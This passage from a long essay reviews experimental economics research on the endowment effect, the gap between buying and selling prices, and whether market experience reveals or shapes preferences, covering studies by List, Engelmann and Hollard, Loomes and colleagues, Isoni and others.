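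Trading cards does not teach people how much they like mugs, so the finding fits poorly with the idea that traders discover their tastes by consuming goods, or that they have moved their valuations towards a price they have seen. It is easier to explain if they learned something about trading in general. A person who has swapped hundreds of cards may feel less doubt about swapping, or may follow a rule such as "always take the one I like better". Plott could describe this as practice removing an obstacle between people and their preferences, while on the constructive view the traders have learned a rule that works for many goods.

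Selection can explain the result just as well. Some people may always have been relaxed about giving things up, whether mugs or cards, and such people may also become active traders. The mug results narrow down what the traders could have learned, but do not make it more likely that they learned anything.

### Why the gap closes from the selling side

The exchange test can't show whether experienced people value their own things less or other people's things more. List (2002), in *Substitutability, Experience, and the Value Disparity*, collected prices for Ripken ticket stubs in "near mint" and "mint" condition from 360 people at sports-card shows in Tucson, Arizona.

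He divided the participants into three groups. Sellers received a stub for filling in a survey and named the lowest price at which they would give it up. Buyers named the most they would pay for one. Compensated buyers did the same, but first received $13.50 or $16.75 in cash, about the average price sellers had asked for a stub of that quality. The cash made up for the value of the stub that sellers had been given. A compensated buyer and a seller both end up with either a stub or some cash, so standard theory predicts that they will value the stub about equally.

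Half of the participants were in an auction with 30 bidders. The experimenter ranked the bids, picked one at random, and sold a stub at that price to everyone who had bid more. The other half marked whether they would trade at each price on a list from $0 to $50, and the experimenter then drew one of the prices. In both procedures, as in a second-price auction, a participant did best by reporting her true value, and List told participants this. The two procedures gave similar results, and he combined the data.

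On average, sellers asked $12.76 for a near-mint stub, ordinary buyers offered $5.08 and compensated buyers offered $4.89. The size of the gap depended heavily on how often people traded:

| | Near mint, no trades a month | Near mint, nine or more | Mint, no trades a month | Mint, nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average selling price asked | $23.40 | $6.71 | $22.21 | $8.33 |
| Average bid | $3.34 | $5.67 | $2.75 | $7.17 |
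| Average bid after receiving cash | $4.75 | $6.17 | $5.06 | $7.65 |

According to List's summary, WTA was about $17 lower among the most active traders, while WTP was only $2 to $4 higher. The $17 figure is for near-mint stubs, and the difference for mint stubs is closer to $14. These amounts are rough because each number in the table is an average over only 6 to 15 people. Similarly, in his analysis of the larger sample, each extra monthly trade was associated with a WTA about $1.07 lower and a WTP about 21 cents higher.

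Economists can explain some gap between WTA and WTP without an endowment effect. People might ask a lot for an item that has no close substitute, because owning it makes them better off and better-off people will pay more for it. If so, a seller's asking price should equal what she would pay if she were richer by that amount. The gap between her two prices is then roughly the extra she would pay per extra dollar of wealth, multiplied by her asking price:

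WTA − WTP ≈ (extra WTP per extra dollar) × WTA

so that

extra WTP per extra dollar ≈ 1 − WTP/WTA

Among people who never traded, WTA was between 4.4 and 8 times WTP. For an income effect to explain this, a gift of $100 would have to raise what they would pay for a ticket stub by $77 to $87.50, which is absurd. Among the most active traders, the ratio of sellers' prices to compensated buyers' bids was about 1.09, which implies an increase of about $8. Even that is high, since List calculates that the increase would be about two cents for someone with a typical income if WTP rose in proportion to income. But with so few people, a gap this small between sellers and buyers could be due to chance.

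The most active traders differed from novices mainly in how much money they wanted for things they already owned. List suggests that experience teaches people to see a sale as a choice between the stub and the money, rather than as a loss. On this account, traders like the stub as much as before but no longer add a premium for giving it up.

Another possibility is that the active traders had a better idea of what a stub would fetch. List had seen a good Ripken stub sell for as much as $40, but the stubs rarely came up for sale. A novice unsure of a stub's value might reasonably ask $23 to sell one, in case it is valuable, and offer only $3 to buy one, in case it isn't. Kling, List and Zhao (2010) develop a related explanation based on commitment costs. Under this theory, someone who is unsure what a good is worth gains by waiting to find out more, so she asks extra to sell today and offers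 less to buy today. They found that the theory explains part of the gap when combined with a simple behavioural anomaly, and that market experience weakens the anomaly.

Ignorance of prices is a less plausible explanation for the mug results, because mugs and chocolate bars are cheap and people know roughly what they cost. Brain scans provide some evidence that selling simply becomes less unpleasant with experience. Asai, Ertac and colleagues (2016), in *Trading experience modulates anterior insula to reduce the endowment effect*, found that experienced traders had less activity in the right anterior insula when selling than inexperienced ones did. The researchers associate activity there with negative feelings. Differences in this activity statistically accounted for some of the link between experience and a smaller endowment effect. However, scientists also link the insula to many other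 things, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

List proposed using the ticket-stub results to correct valuation surveys. If experience lowers WTA by $17 and raises WTP by about $3, the two meet at a point much closer to the novices' WTP. He therefore suggested estimating people's true valuation as

(17 × WTP + 3 × WTA) ÷ 20

The formula gives about $367 for Knetsch's duck hunters, whose WTP was $247 and WTA was $1,044. List stressed that economists would need much more research before using it. The formula also assumes that the price experienced traders settle on is the true one, an assumption Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to. The novices and active traders in the table are different people, so the $17 may not be how much any one person's asking price would fall.

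### What professionals do not unlearn

Al-Ubaydli and List (2016) conclude in their review, *Field Experiments in Markets*, that many anomalies disappear when traders are experienced. Some of the exceptions come from List's own work.

List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, asked people at a card show to bid on bundles of baseball cards. One bundle had ten cards in excellent condition, and the other had the same ten plus three in worse condition. The larger bundle should be worth at least as much, because its owner can throw the extra cards away. People who saw both bundles side by side did value the larger one more. But when different people saw only one bundle each, they bid more for the ten cards than for the thirteen, probably because the extra cards made the whole set look worse. Dealers showed the same pattern, although more weakly.

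The dealers priced cards for a living, so they had plenty of experience and knew the objects well, and the stakes were real because winning bidders had to pay. If they already had a settled value for ten good cards, adding three poor ones could not have lowered it. Their bids seem to have depended partly on what stood out in the bundle they were shown. Years of trading had helped the dealers but had not given them a price for every set of cards they might see. They may also seldom need such prices in ordinary business, where they can compare a set with others on the table.

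Professionals can even be more prone to an anomaly than novices. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) studied traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. Myopic loss aversion combines loss aversion with a habit of looking at results too often. Participants decided how much of a sum to bet on a gamble with a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times the bet and a two in three chance of losing it. Some bet one round at a time. Others set a single bet for three rounds in a row and saw only the combined result.

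Suppose a loss-averse woman feels a loss 1.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Per dollar bet, one round is worth

⅓ × 2.50 − 1.5 × ⅔ × 1.00 = 0.83 − 1.00 = −0.17

to her, so she won't bet. Over three rounds, she loses money only if she loses every time, which has a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. If she wins once she is 50 cents ahead, and if she wins more often she gains more. Her average gain is $1.39 and her average loss is $0.89, and the three rounds together are worth

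1.39 − 1.5 × 0.89 ≈ +0.06

so she will bet. The gamble is the same, but she turns it down when she looks at each result separately.

Students bet more when they decided for three rounds at a time, and professional traders showed this difference more strongly. If trading taught people that losses don't matter much, the traders should have been less affected than the students. Perhaps constantly watching their profits and losses on an exchange had trained them to look at results over short periods. The lack of feedback may also matter, because a trader who turns down a favourable gamble never sees the money she would have made, so the market gives her little reason to change. This comparison is also uncertain because futures traders choose their profession and may have differed from the students before they started trading.

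List cites several studies of ordinary investors, including Feng and Seasholes (2005), Dhar and Zhu (2006) and Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2010), among research that has broadly replicated his results on experience. Dhar and Zhu examined the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Investors who do badly can leave the market, so experience can appear to improve judgment even if nobody improves. More importantly for whether preferences settle, most investors buy shares to make money, not because they like owning them. An investor who learns to sell her losing shares has become better at pursuing a goal she already had, which is different from finding out how much she values a mug or a wetland.

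### The endowment effect among the Hadza

The strongest field evidence against a simple link between markets and consistent choices comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) gave people in different camps one of two similar items and offered to swap it for the other. Hadza in remote camps showed no endowment effect, while those living in an area with more exposure to markets and modern society mostly kept what they had been given.

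This is the opposite of what List found among collectors. It suggests that people may not all start with an endowment effect that experience gradually removes. People in remote Hadza camps share much of what they have, so they may feel little attachment to personal possessions. Dealing with strangers for money may encourage people to think of things as their own, or to be wary of anyone who offers an exchange. However, the researchers could not assign people to camps, so the two areas may differ in other ways, and people who care more about possessions may have moved closer to the market.

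The Hadza and the card collectors had different kinds of market experience. Living near a market exposes people to money, shops and private property, but it doesn't necessarily give them much practice at swapping one object for another. List's inexperienced collectors had presumably bought things in shops all their lives, yet only 3 of 44 swapped. Knetsch's students were also used to shopping. If general market experience were enough to remove the endowment effect, neither group should have shown it. The most active card traders also had practice at giving up things they owned, many times a month. The endowment effect might therefore grow as people become used to private property and then shrink in the few who trade constantly, although nobody has followed the same people through both stages.

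## Experiments that give people trading experience

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random who gets practice at trading. The equation for a person's readiness to swap was *s* = *a* + *b* × *t*, with *a* for temperament, *t* for monthly trades and *b* for the effect of trading. If a coin toss decides who trades, relaxed and possessive people are equally likely to end up in either group, so the average *a* should be about the same in both. The difference between the groups' average readiness to swap is then

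*b* × (average *t* of the practised group − average *t* of the other group)

and temperament drops out even if it changes during the study. A collector who gets bored with his cards halfway through, and swaps more for that reason, is as likely to be in one group as in the other.

Chance can still put more relaxed people in one group, especially if the groups are small. The groups may also become less alike if people who dislike trading stop turning up.

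### Paying novices to trade

List began his 2011 study at a sports-card show in a Chicago suburb in September 2007. He asked visitors to fill in a five-minute survey in return for a piece of sports memorabilia. He kept only the 60 who made no trades in a typical month and signed a promise to return for further experiments. Each could then swap the item for another, as in his earlier test in Orlando.

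After the swap, List split them into two groups of 30. At the top of each hour he switched which group he was filling, so people's group depended on when they reached his table. This assignment was not strictly random, but there is no obvious reason why arrival time would be related to how attached people are to their possessions.

List thanked one group and let them go, and gave the other about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, enough for several dozen trades. He had agreed on the items with the show's dealers beforehand to make sure they would want them. For every trade, participants earned a ticket in a lottery with a $500 prize, and dealers gave them receipts as proof. He ran the swap test again in early December, when he handed out a second bundle, and once more in February, using different items each time. Everyone in the encouraged group who came back had made at least one trade.

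| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 3 of 30 swapped (10.0%) | 10 of 29 (34.5%) | 16 of 29 (55.2%) |
| Not encouraged | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 3 of 28 (10.7%) | 6 of 29 (20.7%) |

The groups started out almost the same. By December the difference between them was larger than chance would usually produce (*z* = 2.13), and by February it was larger still (*z* = 2.71). A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

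To discourage people from dropping out, List promised $500 each to 20 people, drawn by lot, if they had come to every session. Only two people left the study, and a third missed the December session. To check whether these absences mattered, he assumed that the absent people had behaved in the way most damaging to his conclusion, and reported that the results held up. Under that assumption, the February rates become 16 of 30 and 7 of 30, which is still a significant difference. But the December rates become 10 of 30 and 5 of 30, and chance could easily produce that gap.

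The study is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Encouragement raised the February swap rate by 34.5 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 58. List also thought it needed explaining that the encouraged group swapped more than half the time, but 16 swaps out of 29 is well within the range of chance if the true rate were 50%.

Another explanation he considered is that people whom he had rewarded for trading felt that they ought to trade with him too. The exchange test cannot rule this out. Suppose 43% of the encouraged group swapped only to please him, while the rest swapped at the same rate as the other group. The overall rate would be

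0.43 + 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.55

which is what he found, although nobody would have learned anything. Offering some participants a clearly worse item would help to settle the matter, because people who swap to be polite might accept it and people who choose what they like would not.

List concluded that market experience alone can weaken the endowment effect, but the encouraged group had also received free cards and a reason to trade that collectors don't normally have. Someone who wouldn't bother to swap a card for one she likes slightly better might do it if she also got a lottery ticket. The study is good evidence that paying novices to trade makes them more willing to swap, but weaker evidence that a market would have the same effect without the payments.

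### Doubts about the goods and doubts about trading

Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”*, ask why anyone should need so much practice when the exchange test involves no arithmetic and no guesses about what other people will do. Only the most active of List's collectors swapped as often as standard theory predicts. List's 2003 paper also reported an experiment with four weekly trading sessions, after which the endowment effect was smaller but remained. He took this as support for Camerer and Hogarth's view that know-how builds up slowly. Engelmann and Hollard found it even more surprising that people needed intense practice with sports cards before they would readily swap a mug for a chocolate bar.

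They suggest that either choice uncertainty or trade uncertainty can stop people from swapping. Under choice uncertainty, people doubt which good they prefer, because they do not know what the goods are worth or because their own tastes are vague. Under trade uncertainty, they doubt the act of trading. They may overestimate the cost or risk of a deal or, as Plott and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler had suggested, fear offending the experimenter by handing back what looks like a gift.

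Small doubts can have large effects in these experiments because researchers choose goods of about equal value. Let *d* be how much more a person likes the other good than her own, and *c* the cost or risk that she attaches to trading. She swaps only if *d* > *c*. If *d* is spread evenly between −£1 and £1 across people, the share who swap is

(1 − *c*) ÷ 2

with *c* in pounds. This is 50% if people see no cost in trading. If they attach a cost of 60p to it, only 20% swap, even though everyone knows exactly which good she prefers.

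Someone who sees a 60p cost in trading turns down every swap that would gain her less than that, so she never finds out that those swaps were harmless. Similarly, the shoppers in Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's experiment never learned the value of the fruits they did not buy. She does trade when she badly wants the other good, but Engelmann and Hollard suggest that she is then thinking about the good and pays little attention to the risk. They conclude that people learn poorly in a free market because they avoid the trades that would teach them the most.

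### Forcing students to trade

If Engelmann and Hollard are right, people forced to make trades they would normally avoid should soon lose their reluctance, while people who trade as they please should not. They tested this in April 2007 with 74 students, most of them studying economics, at the University of Antille-Guyane in Martinique.

The students began with three rounds of trading. In each round they drew cards that gave them one of two goods: coffee or rice, then crisps or cola, then a notepad or a pen. They had up to five minutes to bargain with each other. In two of the four sessions, with 38 students, people could choose whether to trade and kept whatever they ended up with. In the other two, with 36 students, people kept a good only if it was not the type they had started with, so a student who started with coffee had to trade it for rice or get nothing from that round.

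Engelmann and Hollard also handed out the goods unevenly in the second and third rounds. In a session of 20 students, 12 would get one good and 8 the other in the second round, and the split would be 14 and 6 in the third. Four students and then eight would find nobody to trade with, so students had good reason to hurry. In the model, a student under forced trade compares the other good with having nothing. If the other good is worth £2 to her, she will trade even if she attaches a cost of 60p to trading.

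The students then filled in a survey, and each received another good as thanks. In one session of each type this was a rewritable DVD, and in the other a packet of copy paper. They went one at a time into the next room, where the experimenter offered to swap their item for the other one.

| | Swapped copy paper for the DVD | Swapped the DVD for copy paper | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
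| After free trade | 5 of 20 (25%) | 7 of 18 (38.9%) | 31.9% |
| After forced trade | 11 of 20 (55%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 46.3% |

After free trade, the students' final choice depended on which good they had received (*p* = 0.047, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong less than 5% of the time). After forced trade, there was no sign of a link (*p* = 0.741). Engelmann and Hollard concluded that forced trade had almost eliminated the endowment effect.

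The important test compares the two groups directly, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. Engelmann and Hollard report that the endowment effect was weaker after forced trade, a difference they describe as marginally significant (*p* = 0.054).

Even this seems to overstate the evidence. The size of the difference in their test matches a comparison of only the two groups that received copy paper, where 25% swapped after free trade and 55% after forced trade. The students who received DVDs swapped at almost the same rate in both cases, which should count against a difference. A test of all four groups gives *p* of about 0.2. The average swap rate was 14 points higher after forced trade, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 7 points lower to 36 higher.

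Engelmann and Hollard also acknowledge that their tests treat the students as independent, although the students in a session had just spent three rounds trading with each other and an enthusiastic trader might have won the others over. They think this is unlikely to explain the result, because each student made the final decision alone. However, each entry in the table comes from a single session, so the data can't separate the effect of forced trade from something peculiar to that session.

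Students who chose to trade more often during the free rounds were no more willing to swap afterwards. Three of the ten who never traded swapped at the end, as did three of the ten who had traded two or three times. This fits the idea that people learn little from voluntary trades, but the groups are too small to provide strong evidence.

### What did the traders learn?

Engelmann and Hollard use Plott's hypothesis to interpret their results, saying that traders discover their preferences about trading itself, such as how much they dislike its risks, and not their preferences about the goods. List's 2004 paper had suggested that experienced traders may be more certain of their preferences or of what the goods are worth. If people are learning about goods, they should learn gradually, and what they learn about cards should not help them with mugs. If they are learning that trading is safe,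 they could learn it quickly and apply it to any good.

The experiment in Martinique is a reasonable test of these predictions. Both groups handled the same coffee, crisps and notepads, which taught them little about DVDs or copy paper. If forced trade did reduce the endowment effect, the reduction is hard to explain by greater certainty about the goods. List's results with mugs and chocolate support the same conclusion. But the Martinique result may be due to chance and List's to selection, so both pieces of evidence for trade uncertainty are weak.

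List's 2011 experiment doesn't help decide between the readings. His novices traded sports memorabilia for five months, and he then tested them with more sports memorabilia, so they could have learned about the goods, about trading or about both. The paper also offers a new interpretation, that beginners overestimate how much it will hurt to give something up. On this view, a novice who sells a card discovers that she hardly misses it. That is closer to Engelmann and Hollard's account, because she could also apply the lesson to a mug.

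List also noted that his participants seemed to need more experience than the students in Martinique. He suggested that people in a laboratory may pay close attention to a single task, while visitors to a card show have many other things to think about. Engelmann and Hollard would presumably add that the students had to trade to keep anything, whereas the collectors could turn down a trade and lose only a lottery ticket.

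The students might also have concluded from the forced rounds that the experimenter wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard reply that this would support their distinction between the two kinds of doubt, because worrying about what the experimenter wants has nothing to do with which good one prefers. They add that in ordinary versions of the test people may suspect that they are supposed to keep what they are given. This is a fair defence of the distinction, but it weakens the claim that students learned something about trading, because a student who swaps a DVD to please an experimenter has no reason to behave differently in a shop.

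In the published version, *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010), Engelmann and Hollard call the effect an "exchange asymmetry". They share the objection that the name "endowment effect" implies a cause.

### Practice at choosing without trading

If people hesitate only because they have doubts about trading, practice at choosing between goods should not help them. Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2017), in *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect*, gave people this practice at the University of Nottingham, using expensive organic vegetable crisps and handmade lemonade that participants were unlikely to have tried.

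Fifty-two people each received a packet of crisps or a bottle of lemonade at random. Another 52 chose between the two. Everyone then received more of the goods, ending up at random with either two packets of crisps and one bottle of lemonade or one packet and two bottles. The final bundle was therefore random even for people who had made a choice. When the experimenter offered to swap it for the other bundle, 12 of the 52 people who had not made a choice agreed (23%), compared with 18 of the 52 who had (35%).

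The difference narrowly missed significance at the lenient 10% level (*p* = 0.10), even in a one-sided test for increased swapping. This evidence is about as convincing as that for forced trade, but it suggests a cause other than trading practice, because nobody in the experiment had practised trading before the final offer. Choosing between the goods may have helped people decide which they liked. Humphrey and colleagues also see a possible parallel with the forced trades, since a first decision might make the next one less daunting.

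They also tried to reduce people's doubts about the goods by letting one group taste them first. In that group 46% swapped, compared with 42% of those who had not tasted them. But neither group showed a clear endowment effect, so there was nothing for tasting to reduce. In a follow-up with 184 people, the effect appeared for single items but not for bundles, perhaps because people mind giving up one of two packets less than giving up their only packet.

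### Selling on eBay

In *Trading experience modulates anterior insula to reduce the endowment effect*, Tong and colleagues (2016) used brain scans to study why experienced traders are more willing to sell. They first compared 18 experienced eBay traders with 12 inexperienced ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experience Buying and Selling Reduces Financially Costly Biases*, participants in the scanner used a slider to set prices of up to $50 for goods such as headphones and electric toothbrushes. When selling, they held wooden blocks and imagined that these were the goods. The experienced traders had less activity in the right anterior insula, but this comparison has the same selection problem as List's early work.

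In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 15 inexperienced traders at antique markets in Chicago, scanned their brains during the same task, and gave each of them a bag of goods to sell on eBay so that they would gain trading experience. Each time participants listed or sold an item, they earned a ticket in a lottery with a $1,000 prize. When they returned two months later, the gap between their buying and selling prices had shrunk and the insula was less active when they sold. According to the University of Chicago's press release about the study, *Trading changes how brain processes selling decisions* (2016), the experience amounted to about 20 trades.

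The second experiment compares the same people before and after, so it avoids the problem that frequent traders may be a different sort of people. But the Association for Psychological Science describes no comparison group that had a second scan without selling anything. People may find a brain scanner less unpleasant the second time, or give more careful prices in a task they have done before. List's study did have a comparison group, in which swapping rose from 4 of 30 to 6 of 29 without any encouragement. That is a small change, but retesting could have a different effect on people who name prices in a scanner.

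The scans also offer weak evidence that experience did not change what people thought of the goods. According to the press release, experienced and inexperienced traders did not differ in the parts of the brain that researchers link to liking a product or deciding to buy it, where one might expect such a change to appear. However, a real difference could easily go unnoticed among 30 people. Tong and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which aspects of experience matter. Their novices had to write listings, set prices and part with things they had only just been given, and any of these could have made selling easier the next time.

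## Repeated markets and training in the laboratory

People in a laboratory auction practice only one of the things the eBay novices did, naming a price, and they do it several times within an hour.

### How a repeated auction works

In their 2007 study, Loomes and colleagues put 175 students at the University of East Anglia into groups of five or seven and had them trade tickets for two bets. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of winning £18 and was worth £3.42 on average. The P bet gave an 81% chance of winning £4 and was worth £3.24. Such tickets have private values, meaning that a ticket's worth to someone depends on her own attitude to risk, not on what others would pay.

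A selling auction had five steps:

1. Everyone in the group received the same ticket.
2. A computer asked each person whether she would sell at £9, then at lower prices, until it found the highest price she would refuse.
3. The computer announced the middle one of the group's refused prices as the market price.
4. Everyone willing to sell at that price did so, and the others kept their tickets.
5. The next round began with the same people and the same ticket.

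Each auction lasted six rounds. Buying auctions worked the same way, except that people started with £9 in cash. At the end the computer picked one decision at random to count for real money, and nobody played a bet until then. People therefore learned about prices during the auctions, but not about how often the bets paid out.

Suppose the highest prices that five sellers refuse are £2, £3, £4, £6 and £8. The market price is £4, and the first two sellers sell at that price. The first seller can't get more by pretending to refuse £5, because she would then keep her ticket. As in the auctions described earlier, people do best by reporting what the ticket is worth to them.

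### The gap between buying and selling prices

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) found that the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) persisted in markets where people had a chance to learn. However, Loomes and colleagues cite three studies that ran repeated second-price auctions and found that the gap shrank: Coursey, Hovis and Schulze (1987), Shogren and colleagues (1994), and List and Shogren (1999).

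Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001), in *The Endowment Effect and Repeated Market Trials*, tested whether the auction rule was responsible. Groups of ten traded coffee mugs, some under the second-price rule and some under a ninth-price rule, where eight people buy at the ninth-highest bid. Under the second-price rule, bids rose and asking prices fell over the rounds. Under the ninth-price rule, bids fell and asking prices rose, so the gap between them widened.

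The two rules give people the same reason to be honest but produce different prices. If ten buyers bid £1, £2 and so on up to £10, the second-price rule sets a price of £9 and the ninth-price rule a price of £2. Buyers who follow the price will raise their bids under the first rule and lower them under the second. Learning from mistakes can't easily explain this result, because if beginners bid too little and ask too much, correcting costly errors should narrow the gap between bids and asks under either rule.

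Loomes and colleagues avoided this problem by using the middle price, which is no higher or lower than a typical bid. This also let them separate learning from shaping. The person whose bid sets the price has already named that amount, so following the price would not change her bid. If the market price changes, something other than simple shaping must be the cause.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
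| Average market price, selling the $ bet | £5.40 | £3.83 |
| Average market price, buying the $ bet | £3.75 | £3.64 |
| Average market price, selling the P bet | £3.34 | £3.02 |
| Average market price, buying the P bet | £2.96 | £2.87 |

Most of the change came from sellers, as it did among List's card collectors. By the sixth round, the gap between selling and buying prices was small enough to be due to chance for both bets. With only 33 groups, though, the study could have missed a remaining gap of 50p on the $ bet. This is reasonably good evidence that people correct some of their mistakes in a market.

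It is weaker evidence that each person settled on one value. In the first round, 34 of the 175 students bid more for the $ bet than they asked for it. By the sixth round, 66 did so, 89 still asked more than they bid, and only 20 bid and asked the same amount. The average gap between a student's asking price and bid fell from £1.46 to 53p largely because more students bid more than they asked. Loomes and colleagues conclude that the students' valuations were imprecise and that repetition brought the range of selling prices into line with the range of buying prices without narrowing either much.

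### Do valuations follow the price?

Tufano tested the rival predictions of discovery and shaping with 200 people in 32 separate markets. The good was a drink of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sports drink. Everyone swallowed a 30 ml sample and then stated, in each of six rounds, how much money they would need to drink 60 ml. Those who accepted the market price drank it on the spot. Nobody could resell the drink, and repeated tasting gave people ample opportunity to learn how much they disliked it.

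Tufano had planned to push the markets apart by first asking people whether they would drink it again for 5p, 25p or £1.25. These questions had no detectable effect, so the markets differed at first only through the chance mixture of people in them. A person's market explained 17% of the variation in stated prices in the first round, about what chance would produce, and 57% by the sixth. Prices had become more alike within each market and more different between markets.

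Tufano also estimated that people closed 77% of the distance to the last price in each round. That figure is probably too high. Someone whose answers vary randomly around a fixed value will tend to follow an unusually high answer with a lower one, and so will seem to move towards the price even if she ignores it. Random variation would not make the difference between markets grow, so that growth is much better evidence of shaping.

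Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, ran a more controlled test with 204 students. In one part, everyone owned a ticket with a 95% chance of winning £1 and a 5% chance of winning £50. Before the first round, they chose from a list of price ranges to predict the price another group would reach. For half the students, the list started at "£20 or more" and had £10 to £14.90 in the middle, while for the others it started at £1 to £2 and had £3.10 to £4 in the middle. Both lists covered every possible price, so neither contained information about the ticket.

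The average market price in the first round was £10.19 for students who saw the high list and £6.90 for those who saw the low one. After eight rounds, the prices had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38. The gap had narrowed, as Plott would expect, but it had not closed. Isoni and colleagues estimated that the prices would eventually settle at £6.35 and £4.75, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

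In the other part of the experiment, Isoni and colleagues removed the penalty for mistakes. They mixed people who owned three different tickets in the same market without telling anyone:

- Low-value ticket: 80% chance of £2, 20% chance of £9. Average value £3.40.
- Middle ticket: 50% chance of £7, 50% chance of £9. Average value £8.
- High-value ticket: 20% chance of £7, 80% chance of £14. Average value £12.60.

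The computer accepted only values within the range of a ticket's prizes, so only owners of low-value tickets could name a price below £7, and only owners of high-value tickets could name one above £9. Neither group was a majority, so the middle price always fell between £7 and £9. An owner of a low-value ticket would sell at this price whether she asked for £3 or £6, and an owner of a high-value ticket would almost always keep hers. Their mistakes cost them nothing, so something other than market discipline must have caused any change in their valuations.

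| Ticket | Market | Average valuation, round 1 | Average valuation, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value | Everyone has the same ticket | £4.25 | £3.83 |
| Low-value | Mixed | £4.64 | £5.67 |
| High-value | Everyone has the same ticket | £11.17 | £10.97 |
| High-value | Mixed | £10.91 | £10.09 |

In the mixed markets, people's valuations moved towards a price that was irrelevant to them, especially when the price was high. But people may have been careless because their answers made no difference, so Isoni and colleagues then put the owners of low-value tickets into markets with each other, where asking too much meant losing a good sale. The average price fell from £5.53 to £4.42 over eight rounds, but it remained above the £3.68 in markets where people had never seen the misleading price. Prices for high-value tickets also stayed somewhat lower than in the comparison markets. Both differences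 were significant in one-sided tests but would not have been in two-sided tests at the 5% level, so the evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than the evidence that it occurs.

Prices were not the only influence on the students' valuations. When the owners of low-value tickets joined their new groups, their average valuation dropped from £5.67 to £5.35 before they saw a new price. Isoni and colleagues take this as a sign of underlying preferences of some form and reject the idea that preferences are completely malleable. A student might know that £8 is too much for the low-value ticket and £2 too little, but have no settled view on whether it is worth £3.70 or £4.40. The price she sees could then determine her valuation within that range.

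This account is partly compatible with Plott's hypothesis, but it removes the hypothesis's most useful implication. If preferences exist only as a range, the figure a practised trader settles on depends partly on the market she practised in, so economists could not treat her final answer as the true value that she had misreported at first.

Other studies, including *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, have found less shaping. List and Shogren sold sandwiches with different risks of food poisoning and found that shaping was small, and absent when they gave bidders more information about the goods. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that arbitrary numbers, or anchors, still influenced people's valuations after repeated markets.

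Prices could also influence how much people ask for a good without changing how much they like it. In *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020) gave some participants a university water bottle and asked others to buy one. The owners wanted a median of £4 and the buyers offered £1. Both groups gave similar estimates of what water bottles cost in shops. In a further experiment, sellers asked for about as much as they thought an item of that quality should cost, while buyers offered less because they wanted a bargain.

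A person in a repeated auction may be doing something similar. If she learns that tickets sell for £8, she may refuse £4 because it now looks like a bad deal, even though she would enjoy the ticket no more than before. Isoni and colleagues offer this dislike of bad deals as one explanation of why high prices had a stronger effect than low ones. Markets would then change the price people find acceptable rather than their taste for the good, but the price would still influence the only figure an economist can observe.

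### Preference reversals under repetition

Market experience did much less to remove preference reversals. After the auctions, Loomes and colleagues asked the 175 students to choose between the $ bet and the P bet, and compared the choices with the students' prices.

| Prices from | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
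| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

Total reversals rose slightly in both cases. Selling reversals became less lopsided, mainly because the price people asked for the $ bet fell, but buying reversals hardly changed. Since the students chose only once, the comparison can't show whether repeated choices would have moved into line with the prices. Loomes and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people tend to become more cautious when they repeat such choices, which would make them pick the P bet more often.

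They suggest that repetition affected the gap and the reversals differently because the two have different causes. Someone who asks too much because she thinks she is haggling has misunderstood the auction, and losing a sale may correct her. Someone who prices the $ bet by starting from the £18 prize and adjusting downwards understands the auction, but she can't learn from the announced price that she values the $ bet too highly compared with the P bet, especially if the other traders set their prices the same way.

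Cox and Grether (1996) found more improvement in repeated second-price selling auctions, where reversals became less lopsided and, to a lesser extent, less common. However, asking prices followed earlier market prices. The announced price in a second-price selling auction is low, and the $ bet has a wider range of plausible values than the P bet, so following the price should lower asking prices for the $ bet more. Shaping could therefore have reduced the reversals without any participant discovering which bet they preferred.

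Experimenters have been most successful at reducing preference reversals when people lost money on each one. Chu and Chu (1990) put inconsistent participants through the money pump described earlier, and the participants soon stopped reversing, even with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the effect carried over to hypothetical bets with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. People had mainly learned to put lower prices on long shots, which protects them from such losses whatever their tastes are.

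Braga, Humphrey and Starmer report that a rule like this can overcorrect. In their two experiments, a moderate amount of market experience eliminated the usual reversals. With further experience, people began to make the opposite mistake, choosing the $ bet while putting a higher price on the P bet. They found strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes in the market. Because the $ bet usually loses, a person may keep lowering her bid for it after losses until it falls below her bid for the P bet. Loomes and colleagues did not play any bets until the end, which may be why they did not see the opposite mistake.

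At one point choices and prices agreed, but only because a growing reluctance to pay for long shots had briefly cancelled out the tendency to overprice them. An experimenter who had stopped then would have concluded that the market had revealed people's true preferences. An anomaly's disappearance at one point is therefore poor evidence for the discovered-preference hypothesis, unless the anomaly stays away when people continue.

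### The dispute over training

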